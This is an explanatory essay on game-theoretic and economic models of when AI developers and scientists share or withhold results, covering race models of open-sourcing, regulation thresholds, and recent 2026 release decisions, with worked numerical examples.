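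With two labs and two equally difficult stages, where the first stage earns *c*₁ and the second *c*₂, a lab that finishes the first stage ahead of its rival should publish at once if *c*₁/*c*₂ is at least its chance of finishing the second stage first if both labs could work on it. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen, 2017) derives a general version of this condition for labs that can tell when a rival has finished a stage. For the labs with rates of 2 and 1, the leader needs a ratio of at least 2/3 and the follower only 1/3. The table shows the percentage of the total reward a lab can expect just after completing the first stage ahead of its rival.

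| First stage's share of the reward | Leader publishes | Leader hides | Follower publishes | Follower hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83 | 78 | 67 | 44 |
| 30% | 77 | 82 | 53 | 49 |
| 10% | 70 | 87 | 40 | 53 |

When the first stage earns half of the reward, both labs prefer to publish. When it earns 30%, the faster lab hides its result and the slower one publishes, because the faster lab is more likely to finish the second stage before its rival finishes the first. At 10%, both hide. The 30% case is another possible explanation for why leading developers are now closed and followers are open. Other explanations come from theoretical models in which developers choose whether to open their AI models.

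Heesen proves a more general result under a condition he calls Proportional Credit. For every scientist, a month of work on any stage must earn at least as much credit on average as a month on any later stage. Publishing each stage as soon as it is finished is then the only equilibrium, for any number of scientists and stages, even if nobody knows which results the others have withheld. He credits Banerjee and colleagues, who studied an essentially identical game in 2014, with the first proof that universal sharing is an equilibrium.

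The condition fails if the final stage brings most of the reward, because publishing an early stage then brings little and gives rivals a better chance at the final one. It also fails if both stages bring the same reward but the second takes a third of the time. In that example, both scientists hide their results and each expects half of the credit, as if both had published, so secrecy gains them nothing and delays the result for everyone waiting for it. Heesen therefore expects complaints about secretive scientists to come mostly from people working on nearby projects, whereas breaking the kind of contract Strevens describes would mainly anger direct competitors.

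Both models also assume that the runner-up gets nothing for what the winner has already claimed. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the value of priority in structural biology, where researchers can identify races using a public protein database. Teams that lost received 21% fewer citations and, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), were only 2.6% less likely to publish. In a survey of 877 structural biologists, the average estimate of the chance of losing a project to a competitor was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%. Fear of losing may therefore make scientists more secretive than the true rewards would justify, and AI developers could make the same mistake about their rivals.

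A scientist has to publish to get credit, but an AI company can use an unpublished training method to build a better model, sell access to the model and keep the method secret. It collects the early reward without sharing anything. This is a more basic problem than the size of the last reward, because even very profitable intermediate stages would not make publication the selfish choice. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, treat the norm of sharing as what distinguishes science from other kinds of inquiry. On that view, much of the work inside AI companies is not science.

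Companies can also claim priority without explaining their methods. In 1610 Galileo used an anagram to announce an observation of Saturn, which established his claim to the discovery without helping his rivals. A developer that publishes benchmark scores but no training recipe gets a similar benefit, although its rivals learn more than Galileo's did, because they can see from the scores what is possible.

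Magnus (2018), in *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge*, cautions that formal models of this kind show how scientists could behave under the stated assumptions, not necessarily how they do behave. This caution applies more strongly when the assumptions are based on universities and the conclusions are about companies.

### What patent races add

Economists have modelled similar choices in commercial research, where the prize is often a patent. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights but requires a public description of the invention. Firms in these models must therefore choose between securing an early reward and protecting a lead, as the scientists in Heesen's game do. Unlike those scientists, the firms can also give up.

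A firm that expects its rival to give up may hide what it finds. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms working on a project whose first stage may be impossible. Each firm pays a steady cost until it solves that stage, and neither can see whether the other has quit. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and claim its value, but its rival can then use it to start on the second stage. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose a solution if they find it early and hide it if they find it later, and a firm that has found nothing after long enough quits. As time passes without news, a firm that hasn't solved the first stage becomes more convinced that it can't be solved. A firm that solves it late therefore keeps quiet in the hope that its rival is about to quit.

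Earlier models suggested that one firm's intermediate success always helps its rival, either because knowledge spills over or because the rival learns that success is possible. Song and Zhao show that late successes do not help the rival if firms can hide them. They also find that when the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, a single firm can be more likely to complete the project than two competitors, because each competitor may quit too soon for fear of being behind.

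Firms disclose early results only if a condition that closely resembles Proportional Credit holds. The reward for the first stage, multiplied by the rate at which firms solve it when it is solvable, must exceed the same product for the second stage. If an AI developer's early results earn little, or earn just as much when kept secret, it won't disclose even these. Bostrom thought that a developer might switch from openness to secrecy to protect its lead, whereas these firms switch to discourage a rival.

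In other cases, a firm may publish to affect who wins. An invention must improve on what is already public to qualify for a patent. In *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Baker, Lichtman and Kraus, 2000), a firm that is behind can therefore publish its partial results to make the leader's patent harder to get. A leader can also publish so that its rival expects less from continuing and quits. In *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005), publication extends the race because an invention must now be better to qualify, and the extra time gives a firm that is behind another chance.

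The legal part of this does not carry over well to AI capabilities. Publishing an algorithm may stop a rival from patenting it, but not from using it to train a model, so publication is more likely to shorten the race than to extend it. The discouraging effect on rivals could carry over. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of a patent race. A small head start is not enough if a rival can overtake the leader in one jump. A leading AI developer that discloses its progress might therefore discourage rivals that see no way to overtake it, but publishing its method may help them do so.

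### Would AI developers share only their safety work?

An argument from 2020 applied the models of Strevens and Heesen to companies trying to build AGI. On this argument, most of the profit would come in the last few stages, when a company can deploy its system, so Proportional Credit would fail and developers would not publish by default. The Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to describe their situation better, but developers would not want a contract to share everything either, because some would gain more than others and successful groups tend to think that they are ahead. If safety results do not affect who is first, however, a developer that cares at all about safety loses nothing by sharing them and gains because its rivals become more cautious. Developers would therefore agree to share safety work and keep capability work secret, which would also leave more time before advanced AI arrived.

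The argument holds only if safety results don't affect the race. Its author admitted that some would help a rival's capabilities and that developers might then break their promise. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is an obvious example. In the two-lab example, suppose the leader already uses such a technique and publishing it makes the follower 20% faster. The follower's rate rises from 1 to 1.2, and the leader's chance of being first falls from 66.7% to 62.5%. The leader should publish only if it values the follower's extra safety more than the roughly four percentage points it would lose.

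If the technique is new to both labs and speeds both up by 20%, the leader keeps its two-thirds chance of winning and has no competitive reason to object. But the first discovery takes 3.3 months instead of 4, so the contract leaves less time for other safety work.

Some safety measures instead slow down whoever adopts them, for instance by requiring longer tests. If such a measure made the follower 20% slower, the leader's chance of winning would rise to 71%. The leader would gladly publish it, but the follower would have a competitive reason not to use it. A contract that covers only publication would not remove that reason, so the developers would also have to agree on which of such measures each of them will adopt.

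Even a safety result with no technical value to a rival can reveal how advanced the lab that shares it is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had such a model. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. In another case, however, OpenAI reported that a rumour of someone else's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, led it to start work on the problem within days.

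Ding's model isolates this indirect signal by letting a lab with verified evidence of a danger issue a warning that includes no other information about its progress. The warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would harm both the lab and its rival. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so it is less likely to issue a warning. In a numerical example with invented inputs, 18% of the advanced labs that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

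The rival speeds up because it still thinks it can win. If the leader were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead, as in some of the patent models. So the same news could speed up or slow down a rival, depending on how far behind the rival thinks it is.

Ding proves that if a lab's only reward is a lower risk of the shared accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce that risk on average, because the lab would stay silent if the rival's reaction were likely to do more damage than the warning would prevent. A subsidy for reporting removes this guarantee. A small subsidy can help by bringing out warnings that labs would otherwise withhold, but in the numerical example a large one makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings.

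A confidential channel to defenders works better in the same example, though it reaches fewer of them. When labs can choose between this channel and a public warning, the share of advanced labs that report a danger rises from 18% to 31%, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. A confidential channel suits dangers that other people can fix, such as software flaws. It does much less for the 2020 proposal, which was meant to make rival developers' own systems safer, because the channel hides the finding from those rivals.

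## When would a developer in a race open its models?

In Strevens's model, a team cares only about making the discovery first, but an AI developer may also care how far ahead or behind it is, because a rival that trails slightly today could lead after its next model. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the AI race in terms of this gap and asks when self-interest would lead a developer to open its models. The paper presents this as the first model of the AI race in which players explicitly choose between opening and closing.

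Each developer has a position, measured in units of scientific progress, with a baseline that includes everything it achieves on its own. Opening its model raises the developer's position, because outsiders may extend it or fix its bugs, and a better reputation may help with recruitment. But rivals' positions rise too, because they can study the model and build on it.

For a developer *i*, call the baseline *d*ᵢ and the gain from its own opening δᵢ. Call the gain that *i*'s opening gives to a rival *j* Δᵢⱼ, so that the first subscript is always the developer that opens. (Mladenovic and colleagues define it this way too, but reverse the subscripts in some of their results.) If *a*ᵢ is 1 when *i* opens and 0 when it stays closed, its position is

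μᵢ = *d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all its rivals. Its payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival:

*u*ᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ

The leader's payoff is therefore the size of its lead, and everyone else's is minus their distance from the leader.

Now suppose the other developers have already chosen. Whatever *i* gains from their open models, it gains whether or not it opens its own, so that part cancels. Opening changes its payoff by

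δᵢ − (best rival's position if *i* opens − best rival's position if *i* stays closed)

A developer opens its models only if its own gain exceeds the rise in its best rival's position. The best rival may differ depending on whether the developer opens, which makes the rule sensitive to small errors in the numbers. Under a cruder test that avoids this problem, a developer should open if it gains more than any rival would and stay closed if it gains less than every rival would.

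### An example with three developers

Suppose A starts at 10, B at 8 and C at 3, with these invented gains:

| Developer | Own gain from opening | Gain to each rival | Change in own payoff | Added to total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 3 |

If A opened its models, it would gain 1 but B would gain 2.5, so A stays closed. If B opened, it would gain 1 but A would gain 1.5, so B stays closed too. C opens because it gains 2 by doing so, while A gains only 0.5. None of these choices depends on what the others do, so the only equilibrium is for C alone to open.

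| Who opens | A's position | B's position | C's position | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| Only C (equilibrium) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| Everyone | 13 | 12 | 9 | 34 | 1 |

Total progress is 24 in equilibrium and 34 if everyone opens. The only developer that opens is the one whose openness adds least.

Unlike the teams in Strevens's model, these developers can't escape the equilibrium by signing a contract to share everything. B and C would prefer full openness, but it would halve A's lead. As long as A and B hold the top two places, A's payoff is its lead over B and B's payoff is the negative of that lead, so any sharing agreement that helps one hurts the other equally.

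The result also depends on developers caring about the margin by which they win or lose. Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but C opens to lose by less. A comes first in all eight combinations of open and closed, so if only first place mattered, no choice would affect any developer's payoff, and the model would not predict who opens. The margin may still be a reasonable stand-in for the chance of winning a later round.

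### Why would a follower be likelier to open?

Mladenovic and colleagues argue that developers far behind in the race have more reason to open their models. The leaders are unlikely to learn much from a weak developer's model, so Δ is small, and the weak developer can still attract contributors and improve its reputation by opening. If every developer starts out closed, a weak one is therefore the most likely to open its models.

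This is plausible, but it depends on the assumption about gains. Starting positions have no effect on who opens in the example, because each developer's opening helps both rivals equally and so raises its best rival by the same amount, whichever rival that is. If A and C swapped starting positions and kept their gains, C would open from first place and A would stay closed in last. The leader's own gain might be large, since outside programmers may prefer to work on the best model available.

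Positions do matter when rivals benefit unequally. Suppose C's opening still gives A 0.5 but gives B 5. If C opens, A rises from 10 to 10.5 and B rises from 8 to 13, so B becomes C's best rival. The best rival's position has risen by 3, which is more than C's gain of 2, so C stays closed. The first two units of B's gain do not hurt C, because they only bring B up to where A already was.

### Opening part of a model

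In a second version of the model, a developer can choose any degree of openness from 0 to 1, and every gain scales in proportion. In the case just described, C does best by opening 44% of the way, the point at which B draws level with A. Opening up to that point helps C catch up with A, but opening further mostly helps B pull away as the new leader. With the gains in the original table, the option of partial openness changes nothing, because any increase in openness hurts A and B and benefits C.

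Mladenovic and colleagues prove that this version always has an equilibrium in which each developer picks a definite degree of openness. For the all-or-nothing version, they give a test of whether a particular combination of choices is stable, but they do not guarantee that a stable combination exists.

They treat open weights as an example of partial openness. But one number between 0 and 1 scales the developer's own gain and its rivals' gains together, whereas a real release can separate them. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open come with licences that, according to Lambert, require a separate agreement from companies that run the model as a service once their revenue passes $20 million. Such a licence lets researchers and hobbyists contribute for free while making the release less useful to a large competitor. In the model's terms, it lowers Δ by more than it lowers δ, which could turn a developer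 that would stay closed into one that opens. (Lambert notes that much of this licensing is untested in court.)

In the all-or-nothing version, deciding whether there is a stable combination in which at least one developer opens is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. Three developers have 8 combinations to check, ten have 1,024, and thirty have about a billion. The result therefore matters little for a race among a handful of companies, and Mladenovic and colleagues show how to solve small cases with standard optimisation software. Their hardness proof relies on cases in which one developer's openness sets another back. It does not apply if openness can only help, as in the example, although the problem might still be hard.

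### Does self-interest maximise total progress?

Mladenovic and colleagues give an incorrect condition for when an equilibrium is best for society, which they define as the highest total of all developers' positions. They say it is best if and only if each developer opens exactly when its own gain is at least the rise in its best rival's position. This is the same as the rule for an equilibrium, so it implies that every equilibrium maximises total progress. In the example, the developers follow the rule but reach a total of 24 when 34 was possible.

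The definitions lead to a different condition. When *i* opens, total progress changes by δᵢ plus the gains of all its rivals. If no gain is negative, opening never lowers the total and raises it whenever anyone gains. So if every developer's opening helps someone, only full openness maximises total progress. Private and social interests conflict because rivals' gains add to total progress but discourage A from opening.

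The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from certain requirements, but Mladenovic and colleagues point out that the exemptions don't take account of a developer's place in the race. Suppose that opening its models qualifies a developer for an exemption that saves enough money to fund one extra unit of progress. B now gains 2 by opening and lifts A by only 1.5, so B opens. A would gain 2 but lift B by 2.5, so A stays closed, and total progress reaches 30. A would open only if the exemption were worth more than 1.5 units, and A's opening would add more to total progress than B's.

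### A model in which sharing is free

Young (2025) had already modelled a race with resource sharing in *Who's Driving?*, and Mladenovic and colleagues call its sharing option comparable to theirs. In each of the game's many rounds, a developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on research and whether to share all of its information. Each developer values its own capability and a common pool of knowledge, and dislikes its rivals' capability.

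In the equations, sharing speeds up the sharer's own progress and adds to the common pool, but neither the sharing nor the pool raises any rival's capability. The equations therefore leave out the disadvantage of sharing that drives the 2026 model. Suppose a developer would gain 10 units of capability in a round by working in secret, and sharing adds 20%. If it shares, it gains 12 units, the pool grows, and its rivals gain no capability from the sharing. Under these equations, a selfish developer would share even if nobody else did.

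Young nevertheless derives conditions for an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and shares. Shared knowledge must grow fast enough, audits must be cheap enough, and punishments must be severe enough. But the model's equations for capability don't depend on whether developers cooperate or defect, so the theorem relies on separate assumptions about how much each choice is worth. One condition also gets harder to meet when sharing gives a larger boost to the sharer's own progress, though it should get easier. The proof also uses a result for games in which everyone can see what the others did, but the model assumes that audits catch only 80% of cheating.

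Young's proposal for a club is more useful than the theorem. Members would share their model weights, including those of half-trained models, with each other and keep them from everyone else. Full membership might require a fifth of the computing power of today's leading labs and 80% of the best benchmark performance. A member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours. The threat of losing access to future models gives members an incentive to keep sharing, which a single-round model can't represent. It would still not persuade two leaders who cared only about the gap between them, since any gain for one would be a loss for the other. A club needs members who also value the knowledge itself, or the safety that might come with it. Young concedes that a developer could train a small model below the auditors' threshold and scale it up later, and that rival blocs of countries might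 form rival clubs.

### What have developers done?

The prediction that leaders close their models and followers open theirs roughly fits late 2026, with closed models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index and open ones just below. Amazon's decision to open its new model, Ergo, also fits. Amazon's earlier in-house models were closed and did only moderately well, and growing competition from open models pushed it to open Ergo, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press. Amazon said it opened the model because customers wanted more control. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, against 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so the leaders probably had little to learn from it.

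Alibaba seems to have become less open as it caught up with the leading developers. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8 and called it second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, although it had published neither benchmarks nor weights (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*). It had released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, but it kept those of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model in November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It promised only to make smaller versions available soon (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

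But Alibaba was not clearly ahead of developers that stayed open. Stan reports that in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max beat Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2. On another, it scored 48.5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, whose weights anyone can download, scored 67.2. The two Chinese companies were in roughly similar positions in the race but made opposite choices, so position alone can't explain both choices.

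Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, is harder to explain. It reached the top of the Arena leaderboard within 24 hours of its release in July, according to Sun (孙占卿, 2026), in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”*. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, as a measure of progress in the race. By that measure, Moonshot opened a model that led the field. The closed developers may have had better unreleased models, or Moonshot may have gained unusually much from outsiders, but nobody has measured either.

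Leaders open some models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss roughly matched a model it already sold. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the same week as a more capable model, Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). The rule that followers open their models can accommodate this if it applies to each model rather than each company. The strongest rivals learn little from a model they have already matched, whoever made it. "Developers open what their best rivals can't learn much from" fits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon better than "followers open" does, but it doesn't explain Kimi K3.

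The broad pattern also has other explanations. In a market model, *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company with a modest lead has commercial reasons to open its model, and to close it above a certain quality. Governments may also matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source but asked for security and control in the same speech. Webster also reports that observers have speculated since early 2025 that Beijing will force its developers to close their models. If it did, a Chinese follower would stop opening its models even if its position and gains had not changed.

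### What the 2026 model leaves out

The 2026 openness model of Mladenovic and colleagues does not account for safety. In the example, full openness looks best because it yields the most progress, but it also halves A's lead, the time Bostrom thought a careful developer might need. Some other race models of 2026 include danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Adding a term for accidents to the openness model could change which developers open their models, and would change what counts as the best outcome.

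The model also leaves out computing power. Since Δ can differ between rivals, a modeller could give those with more chips larger gains, but each gain would still be fixed regardless of what else is public. If A and B both release the same trick, the model counts C's gain from it twice, so the total of 34 under full openness is probably too high. Mladenovic and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest relaxing it.

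Everyone in the model also moves once, at the same time. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April and opened a later version in October, while Alibaba moved from open to closed. A developer that can switch has to decide when to open, and may wait until a model no longer helps its best rivals. It can also promise in advance to release a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mladenovic and colleagues propose a version of the model in which developers are unsure how much anyone would gain and such public commitments could affect what rivals do.

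Finally, we lack estimates of the gains on which the rule depends. Leaderboards show roughly where developers stand, but not how much each would gain from a release. Without independent estimates, the rule can fit any choice after the fact, because we can suppose that a developer that opened its model had more to gain than its best rival and that one that stayed closed had less. Testing the rule would require estimating how much of a developer's next model came from outside contributions and how much of its best rival's next model came from the release.

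## How do competition and profit change what developers share?

In their race model, Mladenovic and colleagues treat a developer's gain from opening its AI model as a given number. Economists have tried to explain where that gain comes from. In their models, a developer wants revenue and decides what to share based on its fees, its customers and the help it expects from outsiders.

### Open, then closed, then open again

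*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models one customer over two periods. In the first period, an established developer, the incumbent, is the only supplier. Its customer, the deployer, is a company that builds an application on the incumbent's model, as Cursor does with its coding tool. The deployer pays a fee for each unit of use and puts effort into adapting the model, and a better-adapted application attracts more use. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, where openness means anything that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and legal permissions. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at the low fee.

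Openness helps the incumbent at first, because the deployer can adapt the model more cheaply, uses it more and pays more in fees. Later it helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse the published tools and settings with the entrant's model. Experience works in the incumbent's favour, since a deployer that has used a model a lot finds it cheaper to keep adapting the same one. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open fully, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if

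*kQ* ≥ η

where *Q* is how much it used the model in the first period, η is how open the incumbent was then, and *k* is the strength of learning, meaning how much each unit of use helps with later work on the same model. Xu and colleagues consider only values of *k* so small that a fully open incumbent always loses the deployer.

The table shows their main numerical example for three values of *k*. The fee can be 0.5 or 2.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

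| Strength of learning | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Use, first period | Use, second period | Second supplier | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Incumbent | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by staying almost completely closed. It earns more by opening fully and charging the high fee until the deployer leaves (Harvest). Once learning is stronger, with *k* above about 0.19, future fees are worth protecting, so the incumbent keeps the high fee but cuts its openness from 1.5 to about 0.3 to help the entrant less (Defend). Above about 0.24, it switches to the low fee. The deployer then uses the model so much that the experience gained makes up for the help the entrant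 gets from almost full openness (Dominate). With other parameter values, one or more of these strategies may never be the best.

An open developer may therefore have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident of keeping them. Data on its prices and on how many customers stay would help to distinguish the two, although Xu and colleagues warn that better capabilities or marketing can produce the same pattern. Their reference case is Alibaba, which releases Qwen weights and charges for hosting the models. Alibaba could have been moving from Harvest to Defend when it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, but this is only one possible reading, because nobody has measured how much experience with Qwen ties a customer to it.

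### When a rule requiring openness lowers welfare

If the law requires full openness, nothing changes for a Harvest developer, which is fully open already. A Defend developer has to become fully open, and customers gain because it was already charging the high fee. In the example with *k* at 0.20, welfare (the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users) rises from 56 to 154.

A Dominate developer reacts differently. When *k* is 0.26, it has already chosen an openness of 1.41, so the law adds only 0.09, but that is enough to make it lose the deployer in the second period. It had charged a low fee only to keep the deployer, so it now raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and use in the first period falls by 42%.

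| Welfare when *k* is 0.26 | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent chooses its openness | 29.6 | 129.1 | 158.7 |
| Law requires full openness | 16.6 | 137.5 | 154.2 |

Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The second period improves because the entrant's model becomes easier to adapt, but the first period worsens by more. In their example, the trap appears only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the last 4% of the range they consider, and it never reduces welfare by more than 9%. For a Defend developer, the same law can almost triple welfare.

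Small changes to the assumptions also remove the trap. The main model assumes that experience with the incumbent's model is useless with the entrant's. If that experience is even about 2% as useful with the entrant's model as with the incumbent's, the trap disappears in this example. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 100 chief information officers in which investments in prompts and agent workflows made switching more expensive, but switching can be expensive even if far more than 2% of the experience carries over. The trap also disappears if published material is less than two thirds as useful for adapting the entrant's model as Xu and colleagues first assume.

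If the entrant has to pay to enter the market, the result depends on the size of that cost. A small entry cost makes the trap slightly more likely, because the law brings in a competitor and society bears the cost of its entry. At a moderate entry cost, the incumbent can limit its openness just enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge the high fee as a monopolist. A law requiring openness breaks this monopoly and, in the same example, raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost.

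These results are about public release. A developer that gives documents only to a regulator, as some rules in the EU's AI Act require, doesn't necessarily help a competitor, so it may have no reason to change its fee.

### Rules with a threshold and a penalty

Laws tend to define what counts as open and treat everything else less favourably, as the AI Act does by exempting open models from some duties. They rarely demand full openness. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for falling short of it. The penalty can be the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

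A developer chooses how open to make its model, a specialist company adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. By opening up, the developer gives up licence revenue and has to document the release, but it gains reputation, spends less on hosting and makes the model easier for the specialist to improve.

The penalty is the same however far a developer falls short of the threshold. A developer that would otherwise stay closed therefore gains nothing by opening only partway or by opening more than the law requires. It either opens exactly to the threshold or stays closed and pays the penalty. If both options are unprofitable, it withdraws the model.

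An example with made-up values shows all of these responses. Suppose the model's initial performance is 1, the developer keeps 80% of the revenue from a closed model, full openness brings the developer a reputational gain worth 15% of revenue, and hosting costs 1%. Before any penalty, a closed model earns the developer 0.79.

| Threshold | Developer's payoff if it complies | Smallest penalty that makes it comply |
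|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | None |

At a threshold of 0.6, the developer pays any penalty up to 0.79 and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher. (The formula that Qiu and colleagues give for the boundary overstates the necessary penalty a little, at 0.50 instead of 0.45 in the first row, because it credits the closed model with improvements that the specialist makes only to an open one.)

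If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, so the rule imposes a cost with no benefit. If the penalty is high enough, the effect depends on the model's initial quality. For a weak model, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements add more revenue than the developer gives up. The developer doesn't choose this openness without the rule because the companies first agree on how to divide the revenue, and the rule changes that agreement in the developer's favour. For a stronger model, the rule mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist.

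It also takes a higher penalty to get a developer to open a better model. If the model in the example starts out five times as good, the penalty needed at a threshold of 0.3 rises from 0.45 to 2.4. A flat penalty may therefore lead the followers to open their models while the leader pays and stays closed. In the first section's example with three developers, the leader's advantage grew when only the followers published. A flat penalty could have the same effect if the leader learns much from the followers' models. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty with performance. They model only one developer of general models and leave out safety risks, so they do not work out the effect on a race.

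### Why a large lead favours staying closed

A company can charge no more for a closed model than the value it adds over the best free alternative. *Open Sourcing GPTs* considers a company that also owns some of the applications that use its AI model. The company can open the model, so that outsiders help improve it and those applications earn more, or keep it closed and sell access to everyone else. When the model is only slightly better than the free one, access sells for little and the outside help is worth more. Income from selling access grows with the model's lead, and above some level of quality the company keeps the model closed.

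Data on 86 models fit this prediction. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored out of 100, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This is a correlation, and the data come from the early years of large language models, when many developers were universities or non-profits.

The size of a company's lead also affects which laws it favours. In the model, a company with a small lead gains when the open-source community becomes more productive, while one with a large lead gains when it becomes less productive. A company with a large lead therefore has a commercial reason to support limits on open releases, but this doesn't show that its safety arguments for them are wrong. The leader also sets its price slightly below the one that would earn it the most today, because customers who switched to the free AI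 model would help improve it.

Companies that own a moderate share of the applications are the most likely to open their models. Those with few applications have little use for outside improvements and would rather sell access, while those with most of them do most of the improving themselves and gain little from outsiders. In the data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. Xu and colleagues similarly find that if the incumbent and the deployer merge, the merged company opens its model fully, because its own application team won't leave for a rival.

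A developer can also learn from the people who build on its model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) models this effect and estimates it with data from Hugging Face. In this account, openness attracts developers, the owner learns from their fine-tuned versions and applications, and its next model improves and attracts more developers. Xu and colleagues instead assume that experience stays with the deployer and never improves the underlying model. If Jamison and Yu are right, a follower that opens its model may also catch up faster.

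They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that developers open their models mainly for the long-term benefits. But they inferred those long-term benefits rather than observing them directly. They set the costs so that the model matched what developers did, assumed that developers acted in their own interest, and calculated how large the long-term benefits had to be. Government pressure or a chief executive's belief in openness would raise that figure just as learning from users would.

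### Do open models weaken the incentive to race?

Good open models make closed ones less profitable if customers pay only for what a closed model adds to the best open one. In 2024 this was offered as a reason to doubt the common view that open models intensify the race. Suppose a company sells a closed model worth 7 a month to each customer, and the best open model is worth 4, so the company can charge 3. It is considering an upgrade that would be worth 10. The table shows its revenue per customer over a year if a better open model appears after six months and if none does.

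| Value of the open model after six months | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Extra revenue from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| 6 | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| 8 | 18 | 48 | 30 |
| 9.5 | 18 | 39 | 21 |

If an open model remains worse than the company's current model, it costs the company the same amount whether or not the company upgrades, so the incentive to upgrade doesn't change. If the open model becomes better than the current one, upgrading is less valuable than before.

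One can accept the arithmetic but question the assumed motive, because a company may prefer not to push the frontier forward as long as it earns enough to survive. Suppose the upgrade costs 18 and the company needs 22 a year to survive. If the open model stays at 4, the company earns 36 without upgrading and can wait. If the open model reaches 8, waiting brings in only 18, so the company has to upgrade, which leaves it with 30 after the cost. If the open model reaches 9.5, the company fails either way, because even upgrading leaves it with only 21. Open competition can therefore force a cautious company to speed up even while making the upgrade less profitable, and stronger competition can put the company out of business.

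A leader can also lose the option to pause if its customers are about to get something almost as good for free. Bostrom feared a careless rival, but this could happen even if no rival were close to a dangerous capability.

Other replies concern what the calculation leaves out. Developers learn from an open release how to train better models of their own, an effect that the argument's author acknowledged but did not include. A government that had thought it was too far behind might see an open model, conclude that it could catch up, and start spending with little concern for lost profits. Founders of AI companies also tend to be unusually sure that they will succeed, so poor profits may take years to slow them down.

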